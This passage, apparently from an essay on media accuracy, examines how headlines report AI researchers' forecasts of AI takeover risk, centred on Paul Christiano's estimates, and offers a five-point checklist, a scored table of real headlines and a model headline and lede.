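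Trust in AI scientists is already fairly low. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that they ranked below both climate scientists and scientists in general in Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys between 2023 and 2025, mainly because respondents believed AI research has dangerous unintended consequences. People who distrust AI scientists for that reason may find it easy to believe one who warns about AI.

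The suspicion that warnings are advertising could do more damage. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that when Evan Hubinger backed Coxon in a September post, many people saw it as either a blunder or "fear marketing" before Anthropic's stock market listing. An exaggerated headline about an OpenAI board member invites the same reaction.

### Can careful wording hide a serious warning?

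Headlines can also understate a warning, which people who criticise sensational headlines sometimes forget. Newsweek's line that AI "may try to take over" was milder than anything Christiano said about a takeover. A writer who adds "could", "may" and "might" to every sentence is hard to accuse of exaggeration, but readers can't tell from those words whether the speaker means a chance of one in ten or one in a million.

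Axios attributes part of the problem to a difference in how people inside and outside AI labs talk about risk. In a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but almost nobody elsewhere would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

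The comparison is good because the passenger's own plane may be fine, just as today's chatbots mostly are. It also shows why 10% is not reassuring. The chance of a fatal accident on a large commercial jet flight is well below one in a million, so 10% is at least 100,000 times higher. A nervous passenger can also stay at home, but nobody can opt out of an AI takeover.

Christiano wanted to raise the alarm. Wells reports that he told the Toronto audience not to treat the issue as "an abstract discussion". A story that reported his estimates accurately but presented them as an interesting disagreement among experts would have missed the point of the lecture.

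Some critics would prefer less coverage of such warnings. In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to that view. Its title refers to the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. This is a strong reason to report Christiano's warning prominently, even if an editor thinks he is probably wrong. The principle applies just as well at 10% as at 50%, so it doesn't justify reporting the warning inaccurately.

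One reader may take "high risk" to mean 5% and another 80%. The UN's climate panel publishes a scale on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%, but AI researchers have no agreed scale. A journalist can avoid this problem by printing a number beside the word, if the speaker has given one. "A 10% chance within a year" is more cautious than "will" and more alarming than "could", and is roughly what Christiano said.

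One experiment suggests that outlets needn't lose readers by making their headlines accurate. *When News Headlines Go Wrong*, a doctoral dissertation, includes a 399-person test of three ways to repair a misleading headline: adding a sign of uncertainty, restoring missing context and removing emotional language. The repairs, especially removing emotional language, made headlines more credible and helped people interpret them correctly, without making them less engaging. But people in an experiment aren't scrolling past hundreds of competing headlines, so an editor might reasonably want real traffic figures before being convinced.

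In interviews for the same dissertation, the 12 journalists tended to stress that audiences should learn to read critically, while the 12 readers expected headlines to be trustworthy. The readers have the better case here, because no amount of critical reading would have revealed that the words in Futurism's headline came from a different researcher.

### Five things a report of a forecast needs

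A reader can't make sense of a forecast like Christiano's without five pieces of information:

- **Speaker:** who made the forecast, as opposed to who repeated it.
- **Event:** what is supposed to happen. Losing control, dying and the arrival of superintelligence are different events.
- **Time horizon:** the period the probability covers.
- **Condition:** what has to be true for the probability to apply. An all-things-considered estimate doesn't need one.
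- **Number:** the probability, or the speaker's exact words if they didn't give one.

Here are three real headlines, scored one point for each item they get right. The first is the subheading of Wells's newsletter, the second is Patel's title for the podcast, and the third is Constantin's headline in The Next Web.

| | "AI will probably kill most of us, a top AI researcher said …" | "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government" | "OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%" |
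|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Right, though unnamed | Right (the title starts with his name) | Right, though unnamed |
| Event | Wrong: he forecast a loss of control | Right | Right |
| Time horizon | Missing | Right | Right, if a little loose |
| Condition | Missing | Missing: no slowdown | None needed |
| Number | Wrong: "probably" | Missing | Right |
| Score | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Two paragraphs below the title, Patel's introduction gives the missing condition and number, so anyone who opened the page could find all five details. Wells's article also contains most of them, in Christiano's own words.

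The score is crude because it treats a missing detail and a wrong one alike, though a wrong one is usually worse. Readers can notice that a headline gives no deadline and look for one, but they can't tell from the headline that a deadline is wrong.

An accurate headline for the first Toronto lecture could be:

> AI researcher Paul Christiano sees "high risk" of AI takeover within three years

And the article could begin:

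> The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto on Monday that there is a high risk that AI systems will take control from humanity within three years. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can.

The headline is 13 words long, one fewer than Futurism's. It quotes "high risk" because Christiano gave no overall percentage that night, and it needs no condition because he didn't attach one to that sentence. An editor who wanted a number could add that he had put the risk at 15% in September.

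The opening sentence explains what a takeover is without using the word. An editor short of space could end it after "Monday" and it would still be true, because the coin flip and its condition would be cut together. The next sentence should report that Christiano thinks much of the risk is further in the future but sees some in the next six to 12 months, and that he sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. His remark about people dying can follow, with the words "reasonably likely" left in.
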